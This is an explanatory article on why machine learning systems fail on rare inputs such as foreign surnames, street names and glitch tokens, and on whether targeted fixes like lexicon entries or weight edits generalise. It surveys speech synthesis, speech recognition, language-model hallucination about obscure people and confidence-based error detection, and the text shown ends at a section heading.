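# Fixing machine learning failures on rare inputs: do targeted fixes generalise?

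## Rare inputs, targeted fixes and what it means for a fix to generalise

In machine learning, engineers build software by adjusting a program until its outputs match a large collection of examples, called the training data, instead of writing out the rules. Such systems make more errors on rare inputs, which appeared seldom or never in the training data. Typical examples are unusual surnames, street names and odd strings of text. Developers often repair these errors case by case. A change that corrects particular known failures is called a targeted fix, or patch. It may or may not also correct failures that nobody has reported yet.

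A speech synthesiser is a program that turns text into audio. *Pronunciation Lexicon Specification (PLS) Version 1.0* (Bagshaw, Burnett and colleagues, 2008), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, uses the example of an American English voice that has to read out the name of the Italian film director Roberto Benigni. A voice that follows English spelling habits may well give the surname the hard g of "benignity". The standard's remedy is a dictionary entry that pairs the spelling "Benigni" with the sounds "beh-NEE-nyee". If an engineer adds the entry and the name comes out right, the voice could still use a hard g for the composer Pietro Mascagni, because the entry covers only the spelling "Benigni".

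### From spelling to sound

A speech synthesiser has to convert graphemes, the letters and other units of writing, into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another (the /t/ and /p/ of "tin" and "pin"). The traditional design looks up each word's pronunciation in a table called a lexicon. If a word is missing from the lexicon, it is called an out-of-vocabulary word, and a grapheme-to-phoneme model predicts its pronunciation from the spelling.

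PyPI's *A Simple Python Module for English Grapheme To Phoneme Conversion* describes the steps of a free converter by Kyubyong Park and Jongseok Kim. The program first spells out numbers, so "$200" becomes "two hundred dollars". It then uses the part of speech to choose between the two pronunciations of a word like "refuse", and looks up the remaining words in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a public list of more than 134,000 entries. A neural network predicts the sounds only for words missing from the dictionary, such as the newly coined "activationist".

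Such predictions are often good but sometimes bad, depending heavily on the language. Wirth (2025), in *OLaPh*, measured the phoneme error rate of several converters, which is roughly the share of sounds a converter gets wrong. In English, Wirth's own system had an error rate of 10.1% on a whole benchmark and 16.6% on the words missing from its lexicon. eSpeak NG, an older program that works mainly by rules, had error rates of 14.6% and 25.7% on the same two sets of words. Wirth's system showed no such gap in Spanish (2.6% and 2.1%), presumably because Spanish spelling is a much better guide to sound. Some of the English gap may be an artefact, since Wirth checked the apparent errors by hand and found that many were small differences in how the benchmark transcribes words.

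Many newer synthesisers have no lexicon, so developers cannot add an entry for "Benigni". Kurihara, Ukita and colleagues (2026) explain in *SpeechSplice* that recent systems based on large language models go from text to speech in a single model, and that most of them therefore lost the table that developers used to correct entry by entry. According to NVIDIA's *Grapheme-to-Phoneme Models*, synthesisers that learn from raw spelling also offer no reliable way to correct a wrong pronunciation.

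A language model takes in text as tokens, which are often parts of words, so a rare surname may enter as three or four fragments. How the model processes them depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. To make a lasting correction inside the model, a developer has to change those weights. One way is a weight edit, a small computed change meant to alter one input–output pair. Another is fine-tuning, further training of an already trained model on a small, chosen dataset. Wirth's work includes an unusually large example of fine-tuning, far larger than a patch for a handful of names would need. Wirth extended the token list of a language model built for translation to cover phoneme symbols, then trained the model for 17 more hours on 1.5 million sentences per language to turn it into a grapheme-to-phoneme model.

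Speech recognisers, which turn audio into text, are usually judged by their word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "Please put me through to Mr Benigni in accounts today", which is ten words, and the transcript has "Ben Eni" for the surname, one word is wrong and one is extra, so the word error rate is 2/10, or 20%. In sentences of thirty words, a recogniser that made one error per sentence, always in the surname, would score about 3%. That score would look excellent even though the recogniser always missed the word a switchboard needs most.

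### Four questions to ask of a fix

Does the fix correct the case it was made for? Does it work for the same item in new sentences, voices or tasks (context transfer)? Does it also correct related inputs, meaning other rare items that failed for the same reason but were not in the fix? Does it cause regressions, meaning errors on inputs the system handled correctly before?

For "Benigni", the answer to the opening question is yes, because the engine looks up a word before predicting its pronunciation. The entry therefore overrides whatever the grapheme-to-phoneme model would have produced, provided the engine has loaded it. DAISY, an accessible-publishing consortium, warns e-book producers that a lexicon file has no effect unless each document in the book refers to it.

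A lexicon entry transfers well to new contexts. A developer defines a word's pronunciation once, and the engine uses it wherever the word occurs, including in sentences the developer never considered. The W3C format also allows a speech recogniser to use the same entry. The other remedy that Bagshaw and colleagues show for Benigni is to put a pronunciation tag around the name in the text, but each occurrence then needs its own tag.

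Even a pronunciation lexicon can miss variants of the words it lists. DAISY advises producers to assume that matching is case-sensitive and to list both "acetaminophen" and "Acetaminophen". W3C's *Pronunciation Lexicon Specification (PLS) Version 1.0 Requirements* (2004) considered standard rules for deriving forms with prefixes and suffixes from a single entry, but postponed them, partly because most entries would be proper nouns, which vary less.

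Transfer to related inputs is nil. "Mascagni" fails for the same reason as "Benigni" did: in Italian the letters "gn" stand for a single sound close to the "ny" of "canyon", and the grapheme-to-phoneme model reads them the English way. The entry contains the right answer for one name but does not change the model, so the model's next prediction is as wrong as before. (A Polish surname such as "Przybylski" may fail too, but for a different reason. A fix for Italian "gn" that left it alone would not thereby have failed to transfer.)

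Correcting the pronunciation of "Benigni" is unlikely to cause regressions, since few other words have that spelling and the same correction suits nearly everyone with the name. Other surnames have more than one common pronunciation. Charles Koch, the industrialist, pronounces his name like "coke", while Ed Koch, a former mayor of New York, pronounced his "kotch". A synthesiser that defaults to "kotch" gets the mayor right and the industrialist wrong, and adding an entry for "coke" does the reverse. DAISY gives the similar example of a document about the mobility of old people in Mobile, Alabama. An entry for the city makes the synthesiser mispronounce the adjective wherever it begins with a capital, and DAISY recommends tagging the less common of the two by hand.

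Instead of an entry, the engineer could have written a rule to pronounce "gn" as "ny". Because Italian spelling is very regular, that would fix "Mascagni" along with "Benigni" and many Italian names that nobody has complained about. It would also make the system mispronounce "Agnew" and "Wagner". The rule generalises because it is broad, but that breadth also causes regressions unless something restricts it to Italian names. Wirth's system attempts such a restriction by identifying a name's language before choosing where to look it up, which helps when the identification is right.

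### What people mean by "it generalises"

The "Benigni" entry generalises very well in one sense, since it works in every sentence, but in another sense it does not generalise at all. Researchers use both senses, often without using different words for them.

*HoReN* is a method for making many successive edits to a language model, and *HoReN* (2026) defines generalization as the share of correct answers on rephrasings of the prompt that the edit was for. That is context transfer. The same work defines reliability as success on the original prompt, and locality as the share of output tokens on unrelated prompts that stay the same after the edit. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

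$$\text{OP} = (\text{Reliability} \cdot \text{Generalization} \cdot \text{Locality})^{1/3}$$

By these definitions, the dictionary entry would score 1 out of 1, because it corrects the name, does so in any sentence, and leaves unrelated text alone. "Mascagni" would still be wrong. The score is reasonable for updating a fact, but it does not measure whether a repair also fixes other failures with the same cause.

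*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) uses "good generalisation" to mean that a repair also covers future cases on which the model would have made the same type of error. Its example is an image classifier that fails on a picture with a certain level of noise and may well fail on every other picture with that much noise.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) comes close to keeping all the questions apart. It calls accuracy on the repaired cases efficacy, and it treats a method that falls short of 100% there as no valid repair at all. For the rest it uses two further test sets: a set $G$ of inputs that resemble the repaired ones without including any of them, and a set $D$ of inputs that do not resemble them. If $A$ is the accuracy of the network before the repair and $A'$ its accuracy afterwards, then

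$$\text{generalization efficacy} = A'(G) - A(G), \qquad \text{drawdown} = A(D) - A'(D).$$

The first figure measures context transfer if $G$ contains new sentences about Benigni, and transfer to related inputs if $G$ contains other Italian surnames. Drawdown is a net figure, so if a repair breaks 30 inputs out of 1,000 and corrects 30 others, drawdown is zero despite the 30 regressions. Locality, as defined in *HoReN*, can overstate the damage because it counts any change of output as a loss, including a change from wrong to right.

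Some work adds a further category, portability, which covers other knowledge that depends on the edited piece. *SAKE* (2025), on editing what audio-language models have learned about attributes of sound such as a speaker's emotion, measures this separately from generality, which covers other recordings with the same emotion, or the same question in other words. Portability concerns the consequences of a corrected fact, so it differs slightly from transfer to related inputs in the surname case, where separate errors have a common cause.

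Regressions need to be counted separately from fixed flaws, and the count depends on how many inputs are checked. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) tested repairs to networks that sort clinical requests into those fit for automated planning and those that need escalation. A language model's weight edits removed all 16 of the flaws it had detected, and in the first check 14 of the 16 repairs made no correct decision wrong. A larger search, of about 20 million further requests per repair, found newly wrong decisions in four of the repairs. Two had one each, and the other two had rates of 3 and 38 per million. A scripted repair, which had the advantage of being told the broken rule, also repaired every network but made correct decisions wrong in 6 of 18, in the worst case for 5,074 requests.

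### When a fix that cannot transfer is the right one

A dictionary entry can still be a good fix. It takes little work to add, an engineer can inspect and delete it, and its effects are easy to predict. If the important cases are few and known in advance, transfer to other cases adds little. In its 2004 requirements, the W3C expected many developers to need only one or two extra pronunciations. Apple similarly advised developers using its older Speech Manager software to make a dictionary only for the unusual words that their application needed and the engine got wrong.

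School and university graduations are an everyday example. The list of names is finite, the organisers have it weeks ahead, and each name matters a great deal to somebody in the audience. *A New Use for AI* (Blad, 2026) describes how Tassel, a graduation logistics company, lets each graduate listen to a synthetic recording of their name beforehand and ask for up to three adjustments. If the result is still wrong, a voice actor records the name. The University of South Carolina's *Name Pronunciation for Commencement* describes a similar procedure, in which students submit their own recording after three rejections.

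Peter Lafford, who has announced names at Arizona State University for 30 years, reports in *ASU Graduations are now optimized with AI voices* (2025) that graduates approved about 80% of the synthetic versions of their names. That left about 4,500 of 21,000 names for human readers, which gives some idea of how much repair is involved. Approval is a generous measure of correctness, since a busy student may accept a version that is merely close, but there is hardly a better authority on a name than the graduate.

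Each approved recording is a fix for one person. It is more or less guaranteed to correct that person's name, it only has to work in one context, and it cannot make anyone else's recording worse. But it doesn't help next year's graduate with a similar surname unless the company feeds it back into the model. Blad reports that Tassel refines its system as it adds newly approved pronunciations. This could make the fixes generalise to other names. If it does, graduates whose names are new to the system should reject fewer recordings than before.

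Correct recordings do not rule out other faults. The Hofstra Chronicle reported that a laptop at Hofstra University stores the approved recordings and plays one when a graduate's QR code is scanned, so matching the recording to the person is a separate step from pronouncing the name. Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, used an AI reader at a ceremony in May 2026. Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026) reported that the reader called wrong names and skipped others, and that the college blamed technical issues. One graduate heard her own name while another student was walking, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Students Boo and Jeer as AI Name-Reader Flops Spectacularly at College Graduation*, and better pronunciation would not have prevented that.

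A navigation app or a bank's telephone line differs from a graduation office because new names keep arriving and nobody can approve them all beforehand. Maintainers have worked on the CMU dictionary since 1993, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMUdict* page still tells users to expect errors and omissions, which the maintainers handle by correcting and adding entries. The usefulness of such a list depends on how often the next name is already on it. The grapheme-to-phoneme model predicts the pronunciation of every other name, and adding an entry does not change that model until somebody retrains it on the longer list.

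## Why learned systems fail on rare names and words

When a surname is missing from the lexicon, a grapheme-to-phoneme model predicts the sounds that its letters usually stand for in the training list. This works for most words but fails for names that follow a different convention. Speech recognisers also default to common patterns when they process a rare word, as do language models when a question concerns an obscure person. How much a single repair can correct depends on the details of the failure, which differ between these systems.

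### Synthesis: foreign names read with local habits

An American English synthesiser whose lexicon does not list the Italian surname Macioce must predict its pronunciation from the spelling. In English, "c" before "i" or "e" usually stands for an s sound, as in "city" and "face", and a final "e" is usually silent. A model that follows these patterns would produce something like "MASS-ee-ohss", and each choice would be reasonable for an English word. In Italian, however, "c" before "i" or "e" stands for the "ch" of "church", the "i" in "cio" only marks that sound, and the final "e" is pronounced, so the name is roughly "mah-CHO-cheh". The later stages turn the predicted sounds into audio without checking them against the spelling, so the wrong pronunciation sounds as smooth as the right one would have.

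*Jointly Learning to Align and Convert Graphemes to Phonemes* (2016) gives Macioce as an example of the names that a neural converter trained on the CMU dictionary got wrong. For 13 words in the development set, the converter's output was at least four edits away from the correct string of sounds, and 11 of the 13 were names of foreign origin. *r-G2P* (2022) shows a converter's output for Xochitl, a given name from Nahuatl, a language of Mexico. The converter read the "x" as "z" and the "ch" as "k", as in "xylophone" and "chorus", where the dictionary has "sh" and "ch".

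Learned systems find names harder to pronounce than ordinary words. In *Knowledge of language origin improves pronunciation accuracy of proper names*, Font Llitjos and Black (2001) trained a spelling-to-pronunciation converter on nine tenths of a list of 56,000 common American surnames and first names, and tested it on the rest. It got every sound and stress right for 54.08% of the unseen names. The same technique had scored 74.56% on a British learner's dictionary, which contains few foreign words. The two lists also differ in accent and transcription, so not all of the 20-point gap is due to names.

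That converter had trouble because its list of names mixed many spelling systems without marking which one each name followed. English vocabulary was not the cause, since the converter had learned from names alone. Among the names whose origin Font Llitjos and Black could label by hand, the largest groups were German (96), English (73), Italian (43) and French (40). When they gave the converter an automatic guess at each name's language, its accuracy rose to 61.72%. The guess could be rough. For the Polish surname "Zysk", the top guess was Slovenian, narrowly ahead of Czech.

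Exact match is a harsh measure for names. Font Llitjos and Black wanted the educated American pronunciation, so "van GO" for Van Gogh is correct and the Dutch pronunciation is an error. They also took 20 names that both converters had got wrong in different ways, according to the dictionary, and played both versions to 23 native speakers. The listeners preferred the version made with the language guess 46% of the time and the version made without it 29% of the time, so some "wrong" answers were better than others.

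The pattern has persisted beyond the technology of 2001, since the converters that Wirth compared still made many errors on unlisted English words. Large language models do better, at least in Japanese, where most characters have several readings. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (Koriyama, 2026) tested more than 30 of them on 3,000 sentences. The best model got 0.52% of the phonetic characters wrong, compared with 1.03% for the best conventional tool. That tool had no entry for the word for a sabre-toothed tiger and read it as "kenpatora" instead of "kenshiko". Language models did better on such unlisted words, presumably because many of the words had appeared in their training text. But they also made mistakes that a dictionary prevents. For example, the most accurate model misread the ordinary word for "real name".

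### What changed when the pronunciation stage went

According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), many of the newer synthesisers without a pronunciation stage learn pronunciation from recordings paired with transcripts. Some companies with mature products still convert text to phonemes first.

Dropping the step makes rare names harder because a dictionary entry supplies the sounds of a name directly, whereas a system that learns from recordings needs somebody to have said the name in one of them. Even a million hours of speech contains only about a billion sentences, which *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* calls tiny compared with the collections used for text models. Developers can start from a language model trained on text, which helps with ambiguities such as the tense of "read" but less with surnames, since text seldom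 explains how they sound.

Developers of these systems give similar explanations. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *CosyVoice 3*, attribute mispronunciations to characters with several readings and to words that are rare in or absent from the training data. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *SonoEdit*, attribute errors on foreign names, brands and places to mostly English training data. They assembled 300 proper nouns that one synthesiser got wrong more than 80% of the time. Because they selected the nouns for failing, that figure does not estimate the error rate for proper nouns in general.

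Koriyama measured how skipping the phonetic step affects errors in Japanese text-to-speech. Systems that first used a language model to convert text into phonetic characters, then spoke those characters, had error rates of 2.38% and 2.69%. Four systems that went straight from text to speech had error rates between 3.96% and 13.96%. A speech recogniser checked the output and makes mistakes of its own, so even speech generated from perfect phonetic input had an error rate of 2.10%. The systems with the phonetic step were therefore close to the best score the test could register.

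Some of the improvement may come from extra Japanese training. The synthesiser in the first group was a version of CosyVoice 2 that Koriyama had fine-tuned on Japanese speech, and the plain version, at 12.08%, was one of the four systems it was compared with. The test also covered general sentences, and Koriyama leaves an evaluation on proper nouns to future work.

Kurihara and colleagues collected 50 Japanese sentences in which a synthesiser misread a word, including place names and rare surnames. Without changing any weights, they replaced the model's internal representation of that word with the one it computes from an unambiguous spelling. Listeners nearly always picked the altered version as the correct reading. So the model could already produce the right sounds, but had failed to select them from the original spelling.

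A reasonable argument for dropping grapheme-to-phoneme conversion is that when the model guesses the wrong phonemes, the synthesiser cannot correct the error, and this happens most with words outside the dictionary. A compromise is to convert only the words in the dictionary and leave the rest as spelling.

### Recognition: the expected word beats the spoken one

A speech recogniser scores each candidate word $w$ by how well it fits the sound and how likely it is in that place.

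$$P(w \mid \text{audio}, \text{context}) \propto P(\text{audio} \mid w) \cdot P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Older recognisers computed the two factors with separate models, while most current ones learn both in a single network from transcribed speech. The second factor is no longer available as a separate number, but it still affects the output.

*Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) describes a lecture on animal behaviour in which two widely used recognisers, Whisper and Canary, both transcribed "Lorenz" (presumably Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the field) as "Lawrence". Suppose the audio fits "Lorenz" four times as well as "Lawrence", but "Lawrence" is 50 times as common in the training transcripts. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

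| | Lorenz | Lawrence |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected frequency | 0.00002 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.000016 | 0.0002 |
| Share of the total | 7% | 93% |

The recogniser writes "Lawrence", even though "Lorenz" clearly fits the audio better. It would write "Lorenz" only if that name fit more than 50 times as well. A better microphone or a speaker who exaggerates the final consonant might achieve that.

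Context can also help a recogniser choose the right name. If it made full use of the lecture's subject, animal behaviour, it might treat "Lorenz" as ten times likelier than "Lawrence". The odds would then be 40 to 1 in favour of "Lorenz", or about 98%. When a language model revised the transcripts using both sound and context, it restored the right name. In another lecture, matching on sound alone produced "Margaret Mit", and adding context gave "Margaret Mead".

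The same sentence about Lorenz contained a different kind of error. Canary transcribed the surname Seitz as "zeitz", and Whisper transcribed it as "zaitz". Both recognisers spelled the name phonetically rather than replacing it with a common word, but the sound alone doesn't show whether the name begins with S or Z.

Even the best speech recognisers make far more errors on rare words than on common ones. Shmyrev's *In-depth evaluation of ASR engines* tested two leading recognisers on a standard set of recorded talks and measured errors separately for words outside the 30,000 most frequent. One recogniser substituted a wrong word for 1.52% of all words but 14.69% of the rare ones. The other's rates were 1.51% and 11.88%. These counts include misspellings such as "zaitz", so they do not show how often the recognisers replaced a rare word with a more common one. Error rates are higher still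 for street names, averaging 39% across 15 models in Together AI's *how speech models fail*.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) indirectly supports the role of expectation. It tested dictation systems on English messages with everyday names such as "Maria" and "Notion", and every system wrote names correctly less often than other words. Only the largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, remained clear after correcting for multiple comparisons. Much of the gap came from messages that people whispered or recorded next to a fan. In quiet recordings no system had a clear gap, though with only 123 name words the test could easily have missed a small one.

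Suppose a name is five times less likely than its rival before the audio is considered. The formula roughly predicts that the recogniser will get the name right if the sound favours it by eight to one, but wrong if fan noise cuts that advantage to four to one. With the same noise, the recogniser would still get a common word right if that word was more likely than its rival to begin with.

In the extreme case, the possible written forms sound identical, and a recogniser can only choose the one it expects. It therefore picks the common form unless the context favours the rare one. This happens in Japanese, which has few distinct sounds and many characters that share a pronunciation. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that Whisper recovered very few rare words, particularly in Japanese, and points to these homophones as the reason.

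### Language models: tokens that training hardly touched

A language model's tokenizer usually splits a rare word into several common tokens, each of which appears in many other words in the training data. Glitch tokens, by contrast, are strings that have their own token even though that token almost never appears in the training data.

This can happen because developers build the token list and train the model separately. A common way to build the list is to start from single characters, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merge that pair into a new token, and repeat until the list reaches a chosen size, often 50,000 or more. Any string that is frequent in the sample can become a token, even if it occurs in only one small part of the web. The developers then train the model, perhaps on different text or on the same text after removing spam, logs and other junk.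 If the string occurred mostly in the removed text, its token stays on the list but hardly ever appears in training.

Each token has an input vector, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. Training adjusts this vector only when the token occurs in the input. If a token never occurs, its vector keeps roughly the random values it started with, or shrinks towards zero if the training method shrinks all weights a little at each step. The vector therefore lacks the information that trained vectors contain about a token's meaning and often its spelling.

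Many models also have a separate output vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, which determines how readily they produce it. If $h$ is the model's internal state at some point in a text, $p_t$ the probability it gives to $t$ as the next token, and $\eta$ the size of the training step, then basic training changes the vector by

$$\Delta u_t = \eta\,(y_t - p_t)\,h,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if $t$ really was the next token and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary token, the occasions when $y_t = 1$ pull the vector towards the contexts where the token belongs. For a token that never comes next, every step pushes it away, by an amount that dwindles as $p_t$ approaches zero. The model ends up with an input it cannot interpret and an output it almost never produces, so even a request to repeat the string can fail.

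The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a Reddit member who posted very often in a counting forum. The name had its own token in the vocabulary OpenAI used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the name, it output the unrelated word "distribute". Splitting the name into "Solid", "Gold" and so on would have given the model familiar pieces, but the merging rules keep a string whole whenever it is in the vocabulary. Researchers have since developed tests that search a model's vocabulary for such tokens.

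Speech synthesisers may have a milder form of the problem. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* notes that they can reuse a text model's token list. A token common in text but rare in speech transcripts would then have a well-trained meaning but a poorly trained sound. This is an inference from how the systems work, and it is unlikely to explain most mispronounced names.

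### Facts about little-known people

A language model can have good tokens for a person's name and still lack the facts about that person. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. One large model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. When the team removed documents and retrained a model, its accuracy on the affected questions fell, so the relation is at least partly causal. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured fame by Wikipedia page views and found that increasing model size mainly improved accuracy on well-known subjects.

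The models in those studies are several generations old. Newer models train on more text, so the level of obscurity at which accuracy collapses has presumably moved. But there will always be people who appear in only two or three documents, and a model has little else to learn their birthplaces from.

How a model responds when it lacks a fact matters as much as how often it lacks one, and recent tests measure the response separately. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks for a 200-word overview of a person or thing, including three particular facts, and instructs the model to say it cannot answer if it doesn't know the subject well enough. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) sorts answers into refusals and hallucinations (invented answers). It counts any specific guess as a hallucination, even if the guess is hedged or happens to be right, so "I'm not sure, but perhaps Chicago"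 is a failure. This standard is strict, but sensible if the aim is to learn whether the model separates what it has learned from what merely sounds likely.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, makes that separation. The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they strengthen or suppress one another. They found that the model declines to answer by default, because a group of features that is active for any question pushes it towards replying that it has too little information. When the question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature becomes active and suppresses this default, so the model answers. When the question concerns Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the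 default and the model declines.

The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, and the model quite consistently answered that he plays chess. The intervention added no information about him. It only removed the obstacle to answering, so the model generated something plausible.

Anthropic reports that the same misfire occurs without any intervention. A name may be familiar enough to activate the "known entity" feature even though the model has learned nothing else about the person. The feature then suppresses the refusal, and the model answers anyway. This happened, for example, when the model was asked to name a paper by a researcher whose name it recognised. If this account is right, confident wrong answers are most likely when a person's name occurs often in the training data but the particular fact does not, and less likely when the person is completely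 obscure.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar signals using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate directions. Some directions indicated whether the model recognised an athlete or a film. Strengthening these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known subjects or invent details about unknown ones. The researchers had identified the directions in the base model, the version before chat training, which suggests that recognition came first and that chat training later connected it to refusal.

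The account is fairly credible because two teams found related mechanisms using different methods, but it is still incomplete. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Newer models may also handle unfamiliar names differently.

### Shared causes and arbitrary facts

Some of these failures share a cause with many others, and some affect only one item. A rough test is whether a person who knew the relevant rules, but had never seen the item, would get it right. An Italian speaker reads "Macioce" correctly at first sight, so a model that learned Italian spelling could get it right along with thousands of other names. Learning to say "Macioce" doesn't help with Buccleuch, a Scottish title pronounced "buh-CLOO", which *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*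 uses as an example of a name whose sound is hard to guess from its spelling.

The 2001 experiment gives a rough idea of how many errors a shared cause can explain. Adding the language guess raised accuracy on unseen names by 7.64 points. On a test set of about 5,600 names, that is a net gain of roughly 430 correct names without a dictionary entry for any of them, though it is only about a sixth of the errors. A better language guess would probably have corrected more, but some of the remaining errors must be on names like Buccleuch, and some were disagreements about transcription.

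Many names fall between the two extremes. Someone who knows that Leicester is "LESS-ter" and Gloucester is "GLOSS-ter" has a good chance of getting Worcester right, but the same pattern fails for Cirencester, which most people now pronounce as it is written. Other spellings are regular once the language is known. *say my name*, a public dataset of names and their pronunciations, has about 600 spellings that occur in more than one language, including "Michael", which is pronounced differently in German, French and Italian. A model could learn how each language pronounces "Michael" and still not know which pronunciation a particular Michael uses, because that depends on the person.

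Some recognition errors likewise share a cause, the preference for common words, which a developer could weaken for every rare name at once. In the example above, making "Lorenz" 20 times more likely would correct the error, but the system would also misrecognise some genuine Lawrences as "Lorenz". The choice between "Seitz" and "Zeitz" is different because it depends on how one family spells its name.

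Glitch tokens share a cause, and building the token list from the same text as the model's training data would prevent most of them. Once the model is trained, however, each one needs its own repair, because knowing the correct vector for one is little help in finding another's.

The same division applies to questions about obscure people. Making the "known entity" feature respond less to mere familiarity could replace many confident fabrications with "I don't know", including fabrications about people the developers never considered. But it would not supply missing facts, such as where each person was born. For those, the model needs a document about each person, either in its training data or in its context when it answers.

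## How failures on rare inputs are found

Average scores can hide failures on names almost completely. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, names made up only 183 of the 10,776 words in the English messages, so even the largest gap in error rate between names and other words, 9.7 percentage points, added less than 0.2 points to a system's overall word error rate.

The contrast is greater when testers count errors only on the phrases that matter. In *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) ran seven recognisers on ten hours of Chinese and English speech, mostly podcasts and discussions, in which they had marked 4,723 occurrences of names, products and technical terms. Error rates were 5.31% to 12.91% overall, but 13.61% to 33.81% on the marked phrases. In one sentence, a recogniser wrote "Cloud Code" for the product "Claude Code", which counted as one wrong word in 59, an error rate of 1.69%. Wei and Zhao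 chose many of the clips because they gave recognisers trouble, but error rates on the marked phrases were still 10.65% to 27.31% in a half-hour control set chosen without regard to any recogniser's output.

Averages can also mislead a buyer choosing between systems. Two of the recognisers differed by 0.04 points in overall error on Chinese speech but by 14.62 points on the marked phrases.

### Looking for words outside the lexicon

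The easiest check uses a program to look up every word of the input text in the lexicon and list the ones it cannot find. This needs no output from the system, so a company could check its whole customer list before its telephone system says any of the names.

The resulting list shows which words are unfamiliar, but not which ones the system gets wrong. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested two synthesisers on sentences from audiobooks, using three speech recognisers to check the results. The synthesisers failed on only 3.4% and 4.7% of very rare words, which occur less than about once in three million words of English. A word counted as wrong only if every one of four or eight attempts failed. Across all words, single attempts failed two to three times as often, but even if that ratio held for very rare words, about nine in ten flagged words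 would be false alarms. A list of surnames would probably contain far more real errors, since the converter that Font Llitjos and Black tested in 2001 got nearly half of its unseen names wrong.

The check also misses errors on words that are in the lexicon. For example, the lexicon may list "Koch" with the mayor's pronunciation when the text is about the industrialist.

With speech recognition the input is audio, so the program can only look up the words in the transcript. It would flag "zaitz" for "Seitz", but it would miss the many errors made up of ordinary words. In *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition*, an opinion piece in Speech Technology, Joshua Brown describes dictating an article about northern Japan. The recogniser turned "Ainu", the name of an indigenous people, into "I knew".

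### Confidence scores

A recogniser or language model computes a probability for each token it could produce next, and a detector can flag the words where the model seems unsure. One measure is the probability of the chosen token. Another is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the model spreads it over more alternatives:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. A name usually spans several tokens, so the detector has to combine their scores. *Pisets* (2026), which describes a system for transcribing lectures and interviews, reports that the lowest token probability, or the product of all the token probabilities, works better than their average. This is probably because one wrong token makes the whole name wrong, and averaging makes that token's score count for less.

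A recogniser's confidence is a poor guide to its errors when it mistakes a rare word for a common one, because the same bias towards the common word causes both the error and the high confidence. In the invented example of "Lorenz" and "Lawrence", the recogniser gave the wrong name a probability of 93%, so a detector that flagged everything below 80% would miss the error.

*Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a confidence threshold catches speech recognition errors when the audio is clear but the speech differs from the training data, for example in its rare names, jargon or accents. A threshold on an entropy-based score caught 23.66% of these errors. A small network trained to detect errors from the recogniser's internal state caught 57.96% at the same false alarm rate. The test mixed several causes of error, so the rates for names alone could be quite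 different.

Results are similar for noisy recordings. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) used recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with distant microphones, and measured the share of wrong tokens a detector could find if 70% of its flags had to be right. Entropy found between 4.0% and 18.5% across four collections of recordings. Their own trained detector found between 10.0% and 49.4%, but did no better than entropy on one collection. They counted a token as wrong only if the recogniser transcribed it differently from the distant microphone than from a close one. A name that it got wrong in the same way on both therefore counted as correct, so these figures reflect noise more than rare words.

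Confidence scores cannot flag a word that the recogniser leaves out, because the missing word has no score. Three of the eleven systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* left out 26–28% of whispered words. To find such gaps, Peng and colleagues trained a separate detector that works on the audio frames instead of the transcript.

Language models can be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested models on rare diseases and measured how well various scores separated right answers from wrong ones. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For a model with 32 billion parameters, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.79 on the less rare diseases but 0.36 on the rarest. A developer who discarded the model's least probable answers on the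 rarest diseases would have tended to discard the right ones.

When the same model stated its confidence, the figure on the rarest diseases was 0.905. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored only 0.571 and 0.509 this way, so the technique seems to need a larger model. Even a good ranking will leave many wrong answers among those kept if right answers are scarce. If 5 answers in 100 are right and the developer keeps the ten most confident, at least half of those will be wrong.

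Some models also abstain when they cannot determine the answer, which is a useful warning if it is reliable. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested models on matching historical names from the Mongol world. When given no supporting evidence, several commercial models mostly abstained, while the small open model Qwen3-8B gave a definite answer on all 108 items. The "known entity" features inside language models might provide another warning, but they misfire on names that are only half familiar.

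### Disagreement between models

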